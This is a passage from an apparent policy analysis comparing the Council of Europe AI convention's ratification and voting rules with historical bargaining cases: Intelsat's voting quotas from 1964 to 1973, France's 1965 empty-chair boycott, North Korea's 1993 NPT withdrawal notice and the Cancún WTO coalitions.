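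States that helped to write the convention can join by signing and ratifying it. Other states outside the Council of Europe must wait until it is in force and then need an invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties. Brazil, for example, could not join now, and later any one party could keep it out. Taking part in the negotiations therefore gave states a greater advantage in joining than Hoxtell's description of the treaty as universally open suggests.

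Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties. They can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text, help to settle disputes and hold public hearings. Within two years of joining, each party must report on what it has done. States outside the Council of Europe will also pay towards the conference's costs, in amounts they agree with the Committee of Ministers, the Council's governing body.

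The conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the convention's entry into force. Any early party can therefore block the voting rules until it gets something it wants. If the first five parties include Iceland or Moldova, that state will have as much formal power over the rules as the EU. A government that waits for others to join first will give up this bargaining power.

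One question the rules must settle is how many votes the EU will have, because the Council of Europe text does not specify a number. The UN climate convention gives the EU as many votes as it has member states that are parties themselves. The same formula would currently give it none here, since no EU member has signed separately. The obvious alternatives are one vote or 27, and the choice would make a large difference:

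| Parties | EU's share with one vote | EU's share with 27 votes |
|---|---|---|
| EU and four others | 1 of 5, or 20% | 27 of 31, or 87% |
| EU and all 20 other signatories | 1 of 21, or 5% | 27 of 47, or 57% |

With 27 votes, the EU could win every simple-majority vote alone, even if all the current signatories joined. The others would have good reason to refuse this arrangement or ask for a higher threshold. With a two-thirds threshold, the EU would need five more votes in a conference of all 21 signatories, but it could still win every vote alone in a conference of five parties.

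Changing the convention will be harder than running the conference. The Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment, and then every party must accept it. If the United States joined the convention, it would have no vote in the committee, but it could block an amendment by refusing to accept it. The requirement that every party accept also protects the compromise on companies, since any party that likes Article 3 as it stands can prevent a stricter version. States that want stricter rules could instead write a separate protocol for those willing to join it.

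A party can withdraw from the convention (legally, "denounce" it) at any time without giving a reason. Withdrawal takes effect after the same wait as entry into force, so a state that gave notice on 10 January would be out on 1 May. WAICO, by comparison, requires a year's notice.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026). Fifteen signatories are Council of Europe members outside the EU, and five are states outside the Council: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

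The EU signed in September 2024, and the Commission proposed ratification in June 2025. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* reports. AlgeriaTech's *Why This Treaty Is Different from Everything Before It* dates that vote to 11 March 2026. The EU ratified on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

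The convention needs four more ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. The 15 members that have signed could easily provide all four, so the United States does not have to ratify. This gives small European states some leverage over the EU, which has ratified the treaty and presumably wants it to take effect. But any four of the 15 would be enough, so no single state can demand much.

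Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) gives some reasons for the delay. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote and new national laws, which take time. Some governments may also worry that the conference will gradually narrow their freedom to regulate, while their competitors accept no similar duties.

Slow ratification is not unusual, however. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which also required five ratifications, opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force 31 months later. The United States ratified it in 2006. If four more states ratified the AI convention in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027, almost 31 months after it opened for signature.

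### What the concession bought

All four states that pressed for the opt-in signed the convention, the United States and Britain on the first day and Canada and Japan in February 2025. The American negotiators had made clear that they could not sign a text with binding rules for the private sector, so the concession probably won the American signature. It is harder to know whether the other three would have signed a stricter text without the United States.

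The opt-in did less to bring in the other states from outside the Council of Europe. Of the eleven non-member states that joined the talks, six have not signed, including Australia and Mexico. None of the four states that pressed for the opt-in has ratified the convention. Only the EU, which had opposed the opt-in, has ratified it.

The American signature has also lost much of its value. President Trump took office four months after the convention opened and rescinded Biden's executive order. Hoxtell considers ratification under Trump highly unlikely, and American officials have since said at the UN and in New Delhi that they reject global governance of AI. The negotiators thus changed a permanent text to suit an administration that was about to leave. A later president could still seek to ratify the treaty, as sometimes happens years after a treaty is signed.

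A signature has some legal effect even before ratification. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not defeat the purpose of a treaty it may still ratify. According to Portfolio, the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the AI convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but for now mostly lets governments show support for human rights. They get that benefit when they sign, which may be one reason they are in no hurry to ratify.

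Supporters of the bargain think a loose treaty with many members can do more good than a strict one with few. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed the freedom to fit the measures to national institutions, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција*. A country with little experience regulating AI can start with general principles and get help with the details. The Council of Europe has developed a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, and people from 30 countries attended a training session on it in June 2025.

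Critics argue that the treaty gave up too much where the risk is greatest. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* calls the treaty a commendable achievement but objects to its "get-out clause for the private sector". Adding members also achieves less if they accept only duties they already meet.

Suppose a strict text would attract 10 parties and lead each to prevent 10 units of harm, or 100 in total. If a looser text halves what each party does, it needs more than 20 parties to prevent more harm. In practice, the result depends heavily on who joins, because one party with several frontier AI companies could matter more than ten without any. That was the best argument for trying to get the United States to join. But if it had joined, it could have chosen "other appropriate measures" and changed very little at home.

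Only three signatories have declared how they will treat companies. The EU and Norway chose to apply the full duties, while Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures. The EU will rely mainly on its AI Act, so its choice adds little to what companies there must already do. Norway made its declaration in September 2024, without waiting to ratify, which suggests that the looser clause did not lead every state to do the minimum. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have not yet declared a choice and need not unless they ratify.

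## Intelsat, 1964–1973: votes in proportion to investment

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, owned satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents. In 1964, its founding governments gave the United States control for what they expected to be a few years, in return for a promise to renegotiate. At the start, an American company ran the system and had 61 percent of the votes. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, allowed no member more than 40 percent. The Council of Europe's negotiators, by contrast, put their concessions to the United States into a permanent text.

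### Why the United States shared its lead

In early 1964 the United States was the only country that had launched communications satellites. American officials thought Europe would need many years to launch a competing system, according to a position paper in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*. Congress had created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat) in 1962 to set up a global system with other nations. Comsat raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any international agreement existed.

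The reasons for sharing were mostly political. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests copying Intelsat to govern AI that can do most human intellectual work. It describes a US government that wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. A system imposed on other countries would have been poor propaganda. The government also wanted to prevent a monopoly by AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, which was planning satellites mainly for the busy routes between rich countries.

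The Americans also needed other countries' consent. A telephone call by satellite needs a ground station at each end, and foreign governments decided who could build one on their territory. An international body in which each country had one vote allocated radio frequencies. The position paper accepted that a commercially viable system would need some form of European participation.

European governments wanted access to the technology, a say in running the system and some protection against a lasting American monopoly. They considered threatening to build a rival but realised they could not do it, so they bargained as a group. Comsat wanted to talk to each country separately. The 22 governments of the European Conference on Satellite Communications refused, and Ambassador Ortona wrote on their behalf that they were "determined to negotiate in common". The Americans agreed to this but insisted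 on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

European objections may also have helped stop a plan for the American military to use about half the satellites' capacity. The European conference called the plan a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly refused to join such a system. President Johnson's telecommunications adviser warned that the plan could drive other countries away. Many American experts had also opposed sharing, for technical reasons, and the military ended up with its own satellites.

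The United States kept developing countries and the UN out of the negotiations because it expected them to favour one vote per state. Developing countries still had reasons to join later. For example, a country whose international calls ran through a former colonial power's cables could use a satellite to reach other countries directly.

Soviet officials met the Americans in Geneva in June 1964 and objected to a majority based on telephone traffic. They also complained that Intelsat's committee could impose harsh terms on poor countries that joined late. The Americans replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971.

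### The interim agreement

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces the terms that governments signed from August 1964. Each member had a percentage quota that determined its votes and its share of the costs and the satellites. The estimated cost was $200 million, so each percentage point cost $2 million.

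The United States had a quota of 61 percent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75, Italy 2.2, and Japan and Switzerland 2 each. Ten smaller European states shared the remaining 6 percent, approximately. (Forethought gives the American quota as 60.1 percent, probably a slip.) The quotas came from estimates of telephone traffic. As Forethought notes, these included long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which helped the United States.

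The agreement guaranteed the American majority. New members could together receive no more than 17 percent of the votes, and every founder's share would shrink by the same proportion to make room for them. The American quota could therefore fall no lower than 83 percent of its original 61 percent, or 50.6 percent.

Abbott Washburn, who took part in the permanent negotiations, recalled in an interview for COMSAT History that Intelsat had some 69 members by then. So roughly 50 newcomers shared at most 17 percent of the votes, or about a third of a percentage point each. A seat on the governing committee required a quota of 1.5 percent, so an average newcomer needed about four partners to get one.

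The committee was supposed to seek unanimity. If that failed, ordinary decisions needed a majority of votes cast, which the United States had alone. However, the committee could not meet unless members with at least 8.5 votes between them attended in addition to the largest member. On 14 listed matters, a proposal needed the equivalent of the largest member's vote plus 12.5, or 73.5 when the United States had 61. These matters included the type of satellite, the budget, charges, large contracts, terms for new members and Comsat's fee as manager. The other members together had only 39 votes, so the United States could also veto anything.

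### One contract, vote by vote

Suppose Comsat wants to buy satellites for the first global system, and only the 19 founding members have joined. The contract needs 73.5 votes, or 69.5 if the committee has not approved it within 60 days. To prevent deadlock, the agreement lowered the number of votes needed beyond Comsat's own from 12.5 to 8.5 after 60 days for some decisions about the first system, including contracts.

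| Members in favour | Votes | First 60 days | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | Fails | Fails |
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | Fails | Fails |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, France and West Germany | 73.2 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | Fails | Fails |

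During the first 60 days, the Europeans can block the contract if they vote together. Canada, Australia and Japan supply 8.5 of the 12.5 extra votes the Americans need, so the other 4 must come from Europe. Britain, France or West Germany can each provide these alone, and Italy and Switzerland can provide them together.

If Canada, Australia and Japan side with the United States, the Europeans can delay the contract for 60 days and use that time to bargain, but they cannot stop it. A European boycott would not stop it either, because those three countries have exactly enough votes to make up the quorum. After the 60 days, the United States still needs at least two other governments, because even Britain's votes would leave it a tenth of a percentage point short.

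New members weakened the Europeans further. The founders' quotas shrank as others joined, but the United States still needed 12.5 votes beyond its own. Once newcomers held about 4.4 percent, they could supply those votes together with Canada, Australia and Japan, without any European support. If newcomers reached the full 17 percent, the United States could pass anything with just their votes and its own, provided they all agreed and had found partners to share seats. Even with those conditions, this prospect gave the Americans a reason to welcome developing countries that they had kept out of the original negotiations.

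The committee rarely held these votes. Forethought reports that most decisions were unanimous, though the voting shares probably still shaped the bargaining, as at the IMF.

### Comsat's position and the contracts

Comsat cast the American votes and also managed the system for all members. It prepared the budget, recommended the type of satellite, assessed bids and signed contracts. It was a private company. Telecommunications carriers owned half its shares and the public owned the other half, and the American president appointed only three of its 15 directors. The committee set policy and had to approve contracts above $500,000, but it worked from proposals written by Comsat, its largest member. In a university thesis on Comsat, Smith described reconciling American and international policy as increasingly difficult.

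European governments also wanted work for their own industries. The agreement required Intelsat to buy the best equipment at the best price. If bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery, it was supposed to spread contracts among members roughly in line with their quotas. A French company that charged more or needed more time gained nothing from France's 6.1 percent quota. Even if every bid had been equally good, the formula would have sent about 61 percent of the work to American companies. The purchasing rules also exempted contracts that Comsat had signed before August 1964.

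Two American companies, Hughes and TRW, built the early satellites. Europeans complained that their money was helping American industry extend its lead. They were right about the result, but buying from less experienced companies would probably have raised costs for all members, including those with no space industry. In return for their money, members could use inventions from jointly funded contracts royalty-free in Intelsat equipment, and could nominate technicians to help assess designs.

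### A deadline without an expiry date

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the agreement required a renegotiation. The committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of receiving the committee's report. Governments were to aim for a new agreement by 1 January 1970. The new agreement had to protect existing investments and give every member a chance to contribute to general policy.

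In their 1964 position paper, the Americans predicted that their bargaining power might be greatest in the early years, while they had a monopoly on rockets and satellite technology. They also predicted that Europeans would demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting Comsat run the interim one. The United States agreed to this because it cared most about early decisions, especially the choice of satellite, and wanted the system working quickly.

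But the interim terms remained in force until a new agreement replaced them, so a deadlock would leave the United States with its majority and Comsat as manager. The other members could accuse the Americans of breaking a promise, but they could not end American control by waiting for the terms to expire.

An expiry date would not necessarily have helped the other members. Suppose a permanent agreement is worth 100, and the interim terms give the United States 60 and the others 20 while talks continue. Under Nash's bargaining rule, they would divide the 100 into 70 and 30. If the interim terms were due to lapse, leaving the United States with 30 and the others with 10, the division would be 60 and 40. But if the United States could carry on alone and get 50 while the others got nothing, the division would be 75 and 25. Weaker members gain from an expiry date only if the strongest member would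 lose more than they would when the arrangement ended.

In 1964 the Europeans would probably have been the ones left with nothing. By 1969 they had more experience and their own space programmes, so the same threat would have worked better. A fixed end date is therefore most useful to weaker members who expect their alternatives to improve before then.

### The renegotiation of 1969–1971

Washburn recalled that members wanted an international organisation rather than one dominated by the United States. They wanted to reduce the American vote, end Comsat's control of management and have more freedom to set up regional satellites. *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an American briefing paper, describes the United States' opening proposals of October 1967, which were for a governing body of about 18 members, a yearly assembly of "low key importance" and Comsat as manager "at least for the present".

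The conference opened in Washington in February 1969. After a month it handed the competing proposals to a preparatory committee, which met three times that year. A second conference in early 1970 made more progress because Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. The Americans had originally brought in both countries to balance the Europeans. A working group turned their proposal into a draft during 1970, and a final conference approved the agreement in May 1971. It took effect in February 1973, more than three years after the target date.

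No single member could hold up a new agreement by refusing to join it. An American paper attached to *U.S. Delegation Papers for Committee II* (English, 1969) concluded that a new agreement could replace the old one even if some existing members stayed out, provided they received a fair financial settlement. In principle the other members could have used this argument against the United States, but they would then have needed another country to launch their satellites.

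Other member countries' traffic gave them more practical leverage. Comsat earned money from calls between the United States and countries that could delay ground stations or send more of their calls by cable. Members could also support systems outside Intelsat. In a November 1968 paper now in the National Archives, White House officials worried that changing American policy on regional satellites would help the Soviet Union attract members to Intersputnik.

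Europe's unfinished rocket also helped it bargain, even though Europe still could not launch a competitive system, because the Americans were willing to offer something if Europe gave the rocket up. In January 1971 U. Alexis Johnson, a senior American diplomat, explained in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)* that Washington wanted Europe to abandon its launcher and put the money into the American space programme that would follow Apollo. In return, the Europeans wanted a guarantee that the United States would launch their satellites.

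### What the other members won

DIPublico's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) has the permanent terms:

| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Permanent agreement, 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for votes | Quotas from estimated traffic | Investment shares that follow actual use |
| Largest member's vote | 61%, with a floor of 50.6% | At most 40% |
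| Substantive decisions | Simple majority, or the largest vote plus 12.5 or 8.5 | Four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
| Assembly of member states | None | One vote for each state |
| Management | Comsat | Comsat for six years, then Intelsat's own staff |

A Board of Governors replaced the interim committee. To pass a proposal by a two-thirds majority, a governor with the maximum 40 percent of the vote needed the support of at least three others with a combined 26.7 percent. Under the interim rules, the United States had needed only 12.5 votes from others, even for the most important decisions.

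The change also ended the American veto. With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could still keep its opponents from reaching two thirds. But a proposal could also pass if all but three governors supported it, however few votes they held. On a board of 23, 20 governors could outvote the United States, Britain and France. To block a decision, the United States needed three other governors on its side. Governments would have hesitated to use this power against the member that launched the satellites.

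If a governor's share of the vote exceeded 40 percent, the board divided the excess equally among the other governors. If one governor was entitled to 52 percent and there were 20 others, each of the others would gain 0.6 percentage points. That would barely matter to a governor with 10 percent, but it would raise one with 1 percent to 1.6 percent. Groups of at least five small members from the same region could also have a governor regardless of their combined investment, up to two groups per region and five in all.

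In the new Assembly of Parties, each state had one vote and substantive decisions required two thirds of those voting. The assembly confirmed the head of the organisation, decided on amendments and considered general policy. But much of its work was making recommendations, and the board kept control of satellites, budgets and contracts. The organisations that had invested in Intelsat, mostly telephone authorities, met separately each year to set general rules on charges and access, also with one vote each. Developing countries thus gained a real say in the rules for using the system but much less in what Intelsat bought.

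Comsat lost its position gradually. A new Director General was to take charge by the end of 1976, but Comsat stayed on as a contractor until 1979. Until the Director General took over, a Secretary General could watch Comsat negotiate major contracts but could not take part or supervise the company. The headquarters stayed in Washington.

The agreement also dropped the link between quotas and contracts. Intelsat had to invite bids from around the world and choose the best combination of quality, price and delivery time. If bids were equally good, it had to choose in a way that encouraged worldwide competition. This gave European companies a better chance of winning contracts, but only when their bids were as good as American ones.

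### Permission to build a competing system

The interim agreement set a shared aim of creating a single global system but did not explicitly ban regional ones, although Forethought describes it as disallowing them. The United States could enforce that aim because other Western countries relied on American rockets. The White House's *NSAM 338* (1965), a presidential directive, allowed it to refuse to share space technology. The revised text in the White House's *National Security Action Memoranda (NSAMs)* extended the limits to launch assistance, so the United States would not assist a system that conflicted with the single global one.

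Canada's plan for a domestic satellite made this policy harder to defend. American officials warned in a memo, now in the National Archives, that if the United States launched a fully independent Canadian system, it would have no grounds for refusing to do the same for the Europeans.

Under Article XIV of the permanent agreement, a member planning its own international system had to consult the assembly first. The assembly considered whether the new satellites would interfere with Intelsat's, cause Intelsat "significant economic harm" or hinder direct links between members. It had six months to give its findings, which were only recommendations. Domestic systems needed only a technical review by the board, and military systems were exempt.

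The article did not specify what would happen if neither side won a two-thirds majority in the assembly. The Americans argued that this outcome should count as a negative finding. If all 69 members voted, a regional system would then need 46 votes in favour, so 24 opponents could defeat it. If a negative finding also required two thirds, opponents would need 46 votes.

The difference mattered because Washington linked its launches to the assembly's vote. Johnson proposed guaranteeing a launch for any European system that won two thirds of the assembly, but he thought a system was very unlikely to do so if the United States opposed it as harmful to Intelsat. By August 1971, according to a NASA memo in *The Development of International Space Cooperation*, he was proposing that the United States also launch satellites that lacked two-thirds approval if it did not object to them. Europe still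 could not be sure of a launch, and it went on to build its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

### Why Intelsat lasted until 2001

Intelsat achieved its founders' main aim. It launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. Reaching every continent by then was fast for an international organisation, although about two years later than the interim agreement had planned. Intelsat then kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade.

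The voting rules helped persuade the United States to join by giving it enough control, and the others to invest by giving them enough influence. Members had a financial reason to stay because they earned a return on their capital. Both agreements let members leave with three months' notice, but for years there was no comparable system to join. It is therefore hard to tell how much members stayed because they thought the rules were fair.

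The renegotiation probably made the organisation more durable. Without it, other members would have had to accept a permanent American majority even as their own traffic and technology grew. Under the new rules, a country automatically gained votes if it used the satellites more. The United States lost its majority and veto but kept the largest single vote, the headquarters and a leading role in supplying equipment.

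Intelsat's position weakened as its members acquired alternatives: domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Its rules required equal prices for the same type of service everywhere, so when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries too. This helped customers in places with few alternatives but made it harder for Intelsat to compete. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the American government's political reason for supporting the system. By 2001 developed countries no longer wanted to maintain it as an intergovernmental body, and its members privatised it.

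## Boycott, withdrawal and walkout: France 1965, North Korea 1993, Cancún 2003

The governments that disliked American control of Intelsat stayed in it and bargained for new terms. Dissatisfied members of other bodies have protested more forcefully. France left its seat in the Council of the European Economic Community (EEC) empty for more than six months. North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Developing countries at the World Trade Organization (WTO) refused to negotiate on new subjects, and the conference in Cancún collapsed. The protesters all gained something, but none got everything they asked for.

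### France's empty chair

In March 1965 the European Commission, which proposed the EEC's laws, put forward a plan to finance the common farm policy, give the Community its own revenue and give the European Parliament more say over the budget. France wanted the farm money but not the other two changes. Talks broke down on 30 June, and President Charles de Gaulle told French ministers and diplomats to stay away. The Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory's *The legacy of the Luxembourg Compromise, 1966–1986* traces the boycott to this dispute over farm finance. Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, suggest that de Gaulle was more worried about majority voting.

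*Spanning the river* explains that the EEC's founding treaty would automatically introduce majority voting on 1 January 1966 for subjects such as grain prices, trade agreements and movements of capital. The other five members had 13 votes, one more than they needed to pass a Commission proposal. France could block a proposal with any one ally except Luxembourg, whose vote could not change the result. De Gaulle was therefore objecting to being outvoted in cases where France was almost alone.

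The other five kept meeting without France and agreed a joint position. In theory they could have passed laws with their 13 votes from January, but French officials would have had to apply those laws in France. The five also risked losing the common farm policy and a united position in world trade talks. In October they invited France to an extraordinary Council meeting without the Commission. This was a small concession, since many of France's complaints were about the Commission.

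France also had a lot to lose. Golub and Ovádek, citing several histories of the crisis, conclude that France could not credibly threaten to leave. French farmers expected to gain from the common policy, and their main union opposed de Gaulle in the presidential election that December. He failed to win in the first round and faced a run-off on 19 December. Four days later, France agreed to a meeting.

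When the six ministers met in Luxembourg in January 1966, the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, proposed that the Council never vote when a member said a vital interest was at stake. The other five offered to try hard for unanimity but wanted to keep the option of voting. The *Final Communiqué of the extraordinary session of the Council* (1966), published in the Bulletin of the European Communities, records the result, known as the Luxembourg compromise. All six promised to seek a solution acceptable to everyone "within a reasonable time" when very important interests were at stake. France added that discussion must then continue until everyone agreed. The six noted that they disagreed about what should happen if they still could not agree, but decided to resume work.

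France did get a clear promise that some farm questions would be decided unanimously, including the financing rules and common prices for milk, beef, sugar and rice. But the promise also gave the other five members a veto, which they could use against payments that France wanted.

The ministers accepted only part of a ten-point French list of complaints about the Commission. They agreed that the Commission should contact governments before making important proposals, and should not publish proposals until governments had received them. Foreign ambassadors would present their credentials to the presidents of the Council and the Commission together. The agreement left out the French demands for politically neutral commissioners and strict limits on the Commission's delegated powers. A newspaper report from the time, reproduced in CVCE's *The EEC's majority-voting principle continues to be a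 matter of dispute*, describes the outcome as much weaker than the original demands.

The Luxembourg Compromise did not change the treaty. Pierre Werner, the Luxembourg prime minister who chaired the talks, called its texts statements of political intent. The British government later described it as a "practical understanding" among the original six members (Hansard, 1974).

### How far the compromise slowed decisions

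The usual view is that France won a veto in practice. CVCE (2013), a research centre on European integration, argues that governments let the Luxembourg Compromise degenerate into a right to block even minor measures. Anthony Teasdale, a historian quoted by Golub and Ovádek, thought governments formally invoked it only about ten times in 15 years, but that hundreds of proposals failed because nobody would outvote a member that objected.

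*In the Shadow of the Vote* (Golub 1999) studied 1,262 proposals for directives, the laws that set goals for each member to meet. The median time to adoption fell from 1,177 days to 236 between 1974 and 1978, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the Council had been paralysed since 1966. The worst slowdown came between 1979 and 1983.

Golub and Ovádek then examined 1,616 proposals of all kinds from 1973 to 1976. About 70 percent came under majority voting, and the Council adopted these faster than proposals that needed unanimity. For a proposal still pending after three weeks, majority voting raised the rate of adoption by nearly 30 percent. The increase was 70 percent after three months and 125 percent after a year. The formal voting rule should have made little difference if every member could in practice veto any proposal.

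The same study also contains evidence that governments avoided majority votes. The Commission based 21 farm tariff proposals on a treaty article that allowed majority voting, and the Council moved 19 of them to an article that normally required unanimity. In one 1975 case, Ireland alone opposed lower tariffs on several kinds of fish. It gave way on some of them, and a Commission official attributed this to the prospect of a vote. But the Council then adopted the measure under the unanimity article, with higher duties on mackerel and herring than the Commission had proposed.

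Another problem, as König (2008) points out, is that even Golub's longest series starts two years after the compromise, so it cannot be used to compare decisions before and after. Golub and Ovádek help fill this gap by citing separate research, which found that the Community passed significantly fewer laws during the boycott but that the effect did not obviously last beyond 1965. However, a count of laws does not measure their content, and governments may have kept up the number by weakening what they passed.

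The evidence suggests that the compromise slowed decisions less than most historians have claimed, though it may still have had some effect. Subjects that required unanimity may also have been harder to settle under any rule, in which case these comparisons exaggerate the benefit of majority voting.

The compromise also gave other members an argument they could use. In 1974 the leaders of the nine member states agreed to stop requiring unanimity for every decision. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, told Parliament that Britain could still protect its important interests. Golub and Ovádek find that the Council worked no faster after the 1974 agreement than before. In their view, majority voting had been working all along, so the agreement had little to restore.

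### North Korea's three months' notice

North Korea's dispute was with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that NPT members without nuclear weapons are not building them. By early 1993 the agency suspected that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted, and demanded a special inspection of two undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and also objected to military exercises by the United States and South Korea.

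The NPT lets a member leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons, but it does not need their permission. North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993, so its withdrawal was due to take effect on 12 June. In May the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider, with China and Pakistan abstaining.

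The other members of the treaty did not need North Korea's money or expertise, but they had reason to fear what it would do outside the treaty. Leaving would end its inspection duties, and the head of the CIA had told Congress that North Korea might have enough material for a bomb. *VOA Note #13* (Quinones, 2008), a memoir by the American note-taker at the talks, adds that Washington feared other states would follow. A departure in 1993 was especially awkward because members had to decide in 1995 whether to extend the treaty.

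The notice period set a deadline for everyone to choose. Suppose a state would gain 10 by leaving and the other members would lose 30. Any concession worth between 10 and 30 would leave both sides better off than a withdrawal. Early in the notice period, either side can refuse an offer and hope for a better one. On the last day a refusal means withdrawal, so both have reason to accept anything in that range. But if each expects the other to give way first, they can miss the deadline and lose the 20 they could have shared.

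Talks between the United States and North Korea began in New York on 2 June. By Quinones's account, the chief North Korean negotiator, Kang Sok Ju, stalled in the hope of winning more at the last minute. His American counterpart, Robert Gallucci, kept repeating his offer and said he had no authority to change it. At the end of 10 June, Kang had only what Gallucci had offered that morning: a joint statement, a promise not to threaten force, and an assurance that the United States would not use nuclear weapons first while North Korea stayed in the treaty.

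The Americans wanted North Korea to commit to remaining in the NPT. On 11 June, the day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, a North Korean official suggested that his country could "suspend" it instead. The *Joint Statement* (1993) records that North Korea decided unilaterally to suspend its withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary". The statement also promised further talks between the two governments on an equal basis, which was valuable to North Korea because the United States did not recognise its government.

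Quinones remembers a North Korean promise to maintain full inspections in return. The published statement is weaker. It lists the impartial application of these inspections among agreed principles but gives no date and does not specify who must do what. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinton Must Press Ahead to End North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Threat* complained that North Korea had not pledged to let inspectors back in and might only be buying time. *Reprieve but not a pardon*, in *Arms Control Today*, argued that the delay gave diplomats time to bring North Korea back into full compliance. Both readings were reasonable. An analyst who had visited Pyongyang that May argued in the Nautilus Institute's *Dynamics of Non Proliferation in Korea* that North Korea's leaders had not decided whether to build a usable weapon or trade most of the programme for concessions.

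After the press conference, Kang told Gallucci privately that North Korea's army would never accept the term "special inspection". Gallucci eventually agreed not to use it in future agreements. This protected North Korea, at least in wording, from the demand that had led it to give notice of withdrawal.

Suspending the notice also allowed North Korea to claim later that it had already served all but one day of the three months. A treaty can prevent this by requiring a state that changes its mind to cancel its notice, and to give new notice if it later decides to leave. The European Court of Justice came close to such a rule in 2018, when it held that a member leaving the EU could revoke its notice, but only unequivocally and unconditionally. North Korea's suspension would have failed that test. A longer notice period, such as WAICO's one year, gives diplomats more time to find a compromise,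 but it also gives the departing state more time to seek concessions.

### The Agreed Framework and how it ended

The suspension did not settle the dispute. In 1994 North Korea removed fuel from its reactor, which made it harder to work out how much plutonium it had produced, and then left the IAEA while remaining in the NPT. The American government considered military action. Former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang in June and helped to restart negotiations, which ended that October in the Agreed Framework. The text in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994) divided the bargain into steps:

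| Stage | United States and its partners | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| First three months | Start deliveries of heavy oil | Freeze its existing reactors within one month, with IAEA monitoring |
| Until the first new reactor was ready | Supply 500,000 tons of oil a year, after a build-up | Keep the freeze in place |
| After a contract for new reactors | Build them | Allow routine inspections at sites outside the freeze |
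| When much of the project was complete | Hold back key nuclear parts until inspectors were satisfied | Comply fully with inspections, including checks on its past declarations |
| On completion, with a target of 2003 | Provide about 2,000 megawatts of capacity | Dismantle the old reactors |

The new reactors were less suited to making weapons material. The United States also promised formal assurances that it would not threaten or use nuclear weapons against North Korea, and the two governments agreed to lower trade barriers and work towards normal relations. North Korea agreed to stay in the NPT.

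North Korea did not have to allow full checks on its past activities for several years, although these had caused the dispute. This order gave each side something to withhold if the other cheated, and the freeze began almost at once. But any delay to the reactors also postponed the inspections. An international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization, had to finance and build the reactors. The builders did not pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002, about a year before the project was supposed to be complete.

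In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. They said North Korean officials had admitted it, but North Korea later denied this. The consortium stopped the oil shipments, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003) reports that on 10 January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT, effective the next day. North Korea relied on the notice it had suspended in 1993. It said it had no intention of making nuclear weapons, but tested one in 2006. The consortium abandoned the reactors that year.

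In return for the concession, North Korea froze plutonium production at its main nuclear site for eight years. The freeze was useful, even though North Korea evaded the purpose of the deal. It received oil and a long delay to the inspections, but did not get a finished reactor or normal relations with the United States.

The NPT survived better than American officials had feared. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and no other member withdrew in the twenty years after North Korea's announcement. The members have never formally agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid.

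### The coalitions at Cancún

The developing countries that protested in Cancún in September 2003 wanted to stay in the WTO but disliked what it was about to negotiate. Rich members wanted new rules on foreign investment, competition policy, government purchasing and customs procedures, known as the "Singapore issues" after the 1996 conference where ministers took them up. Many poorer countries feared that the rules would restrict their policies and cost money to apply. They also wanted the United States and the EU to cut the farm subsidies that lowered prices for farmers in poorer countries.

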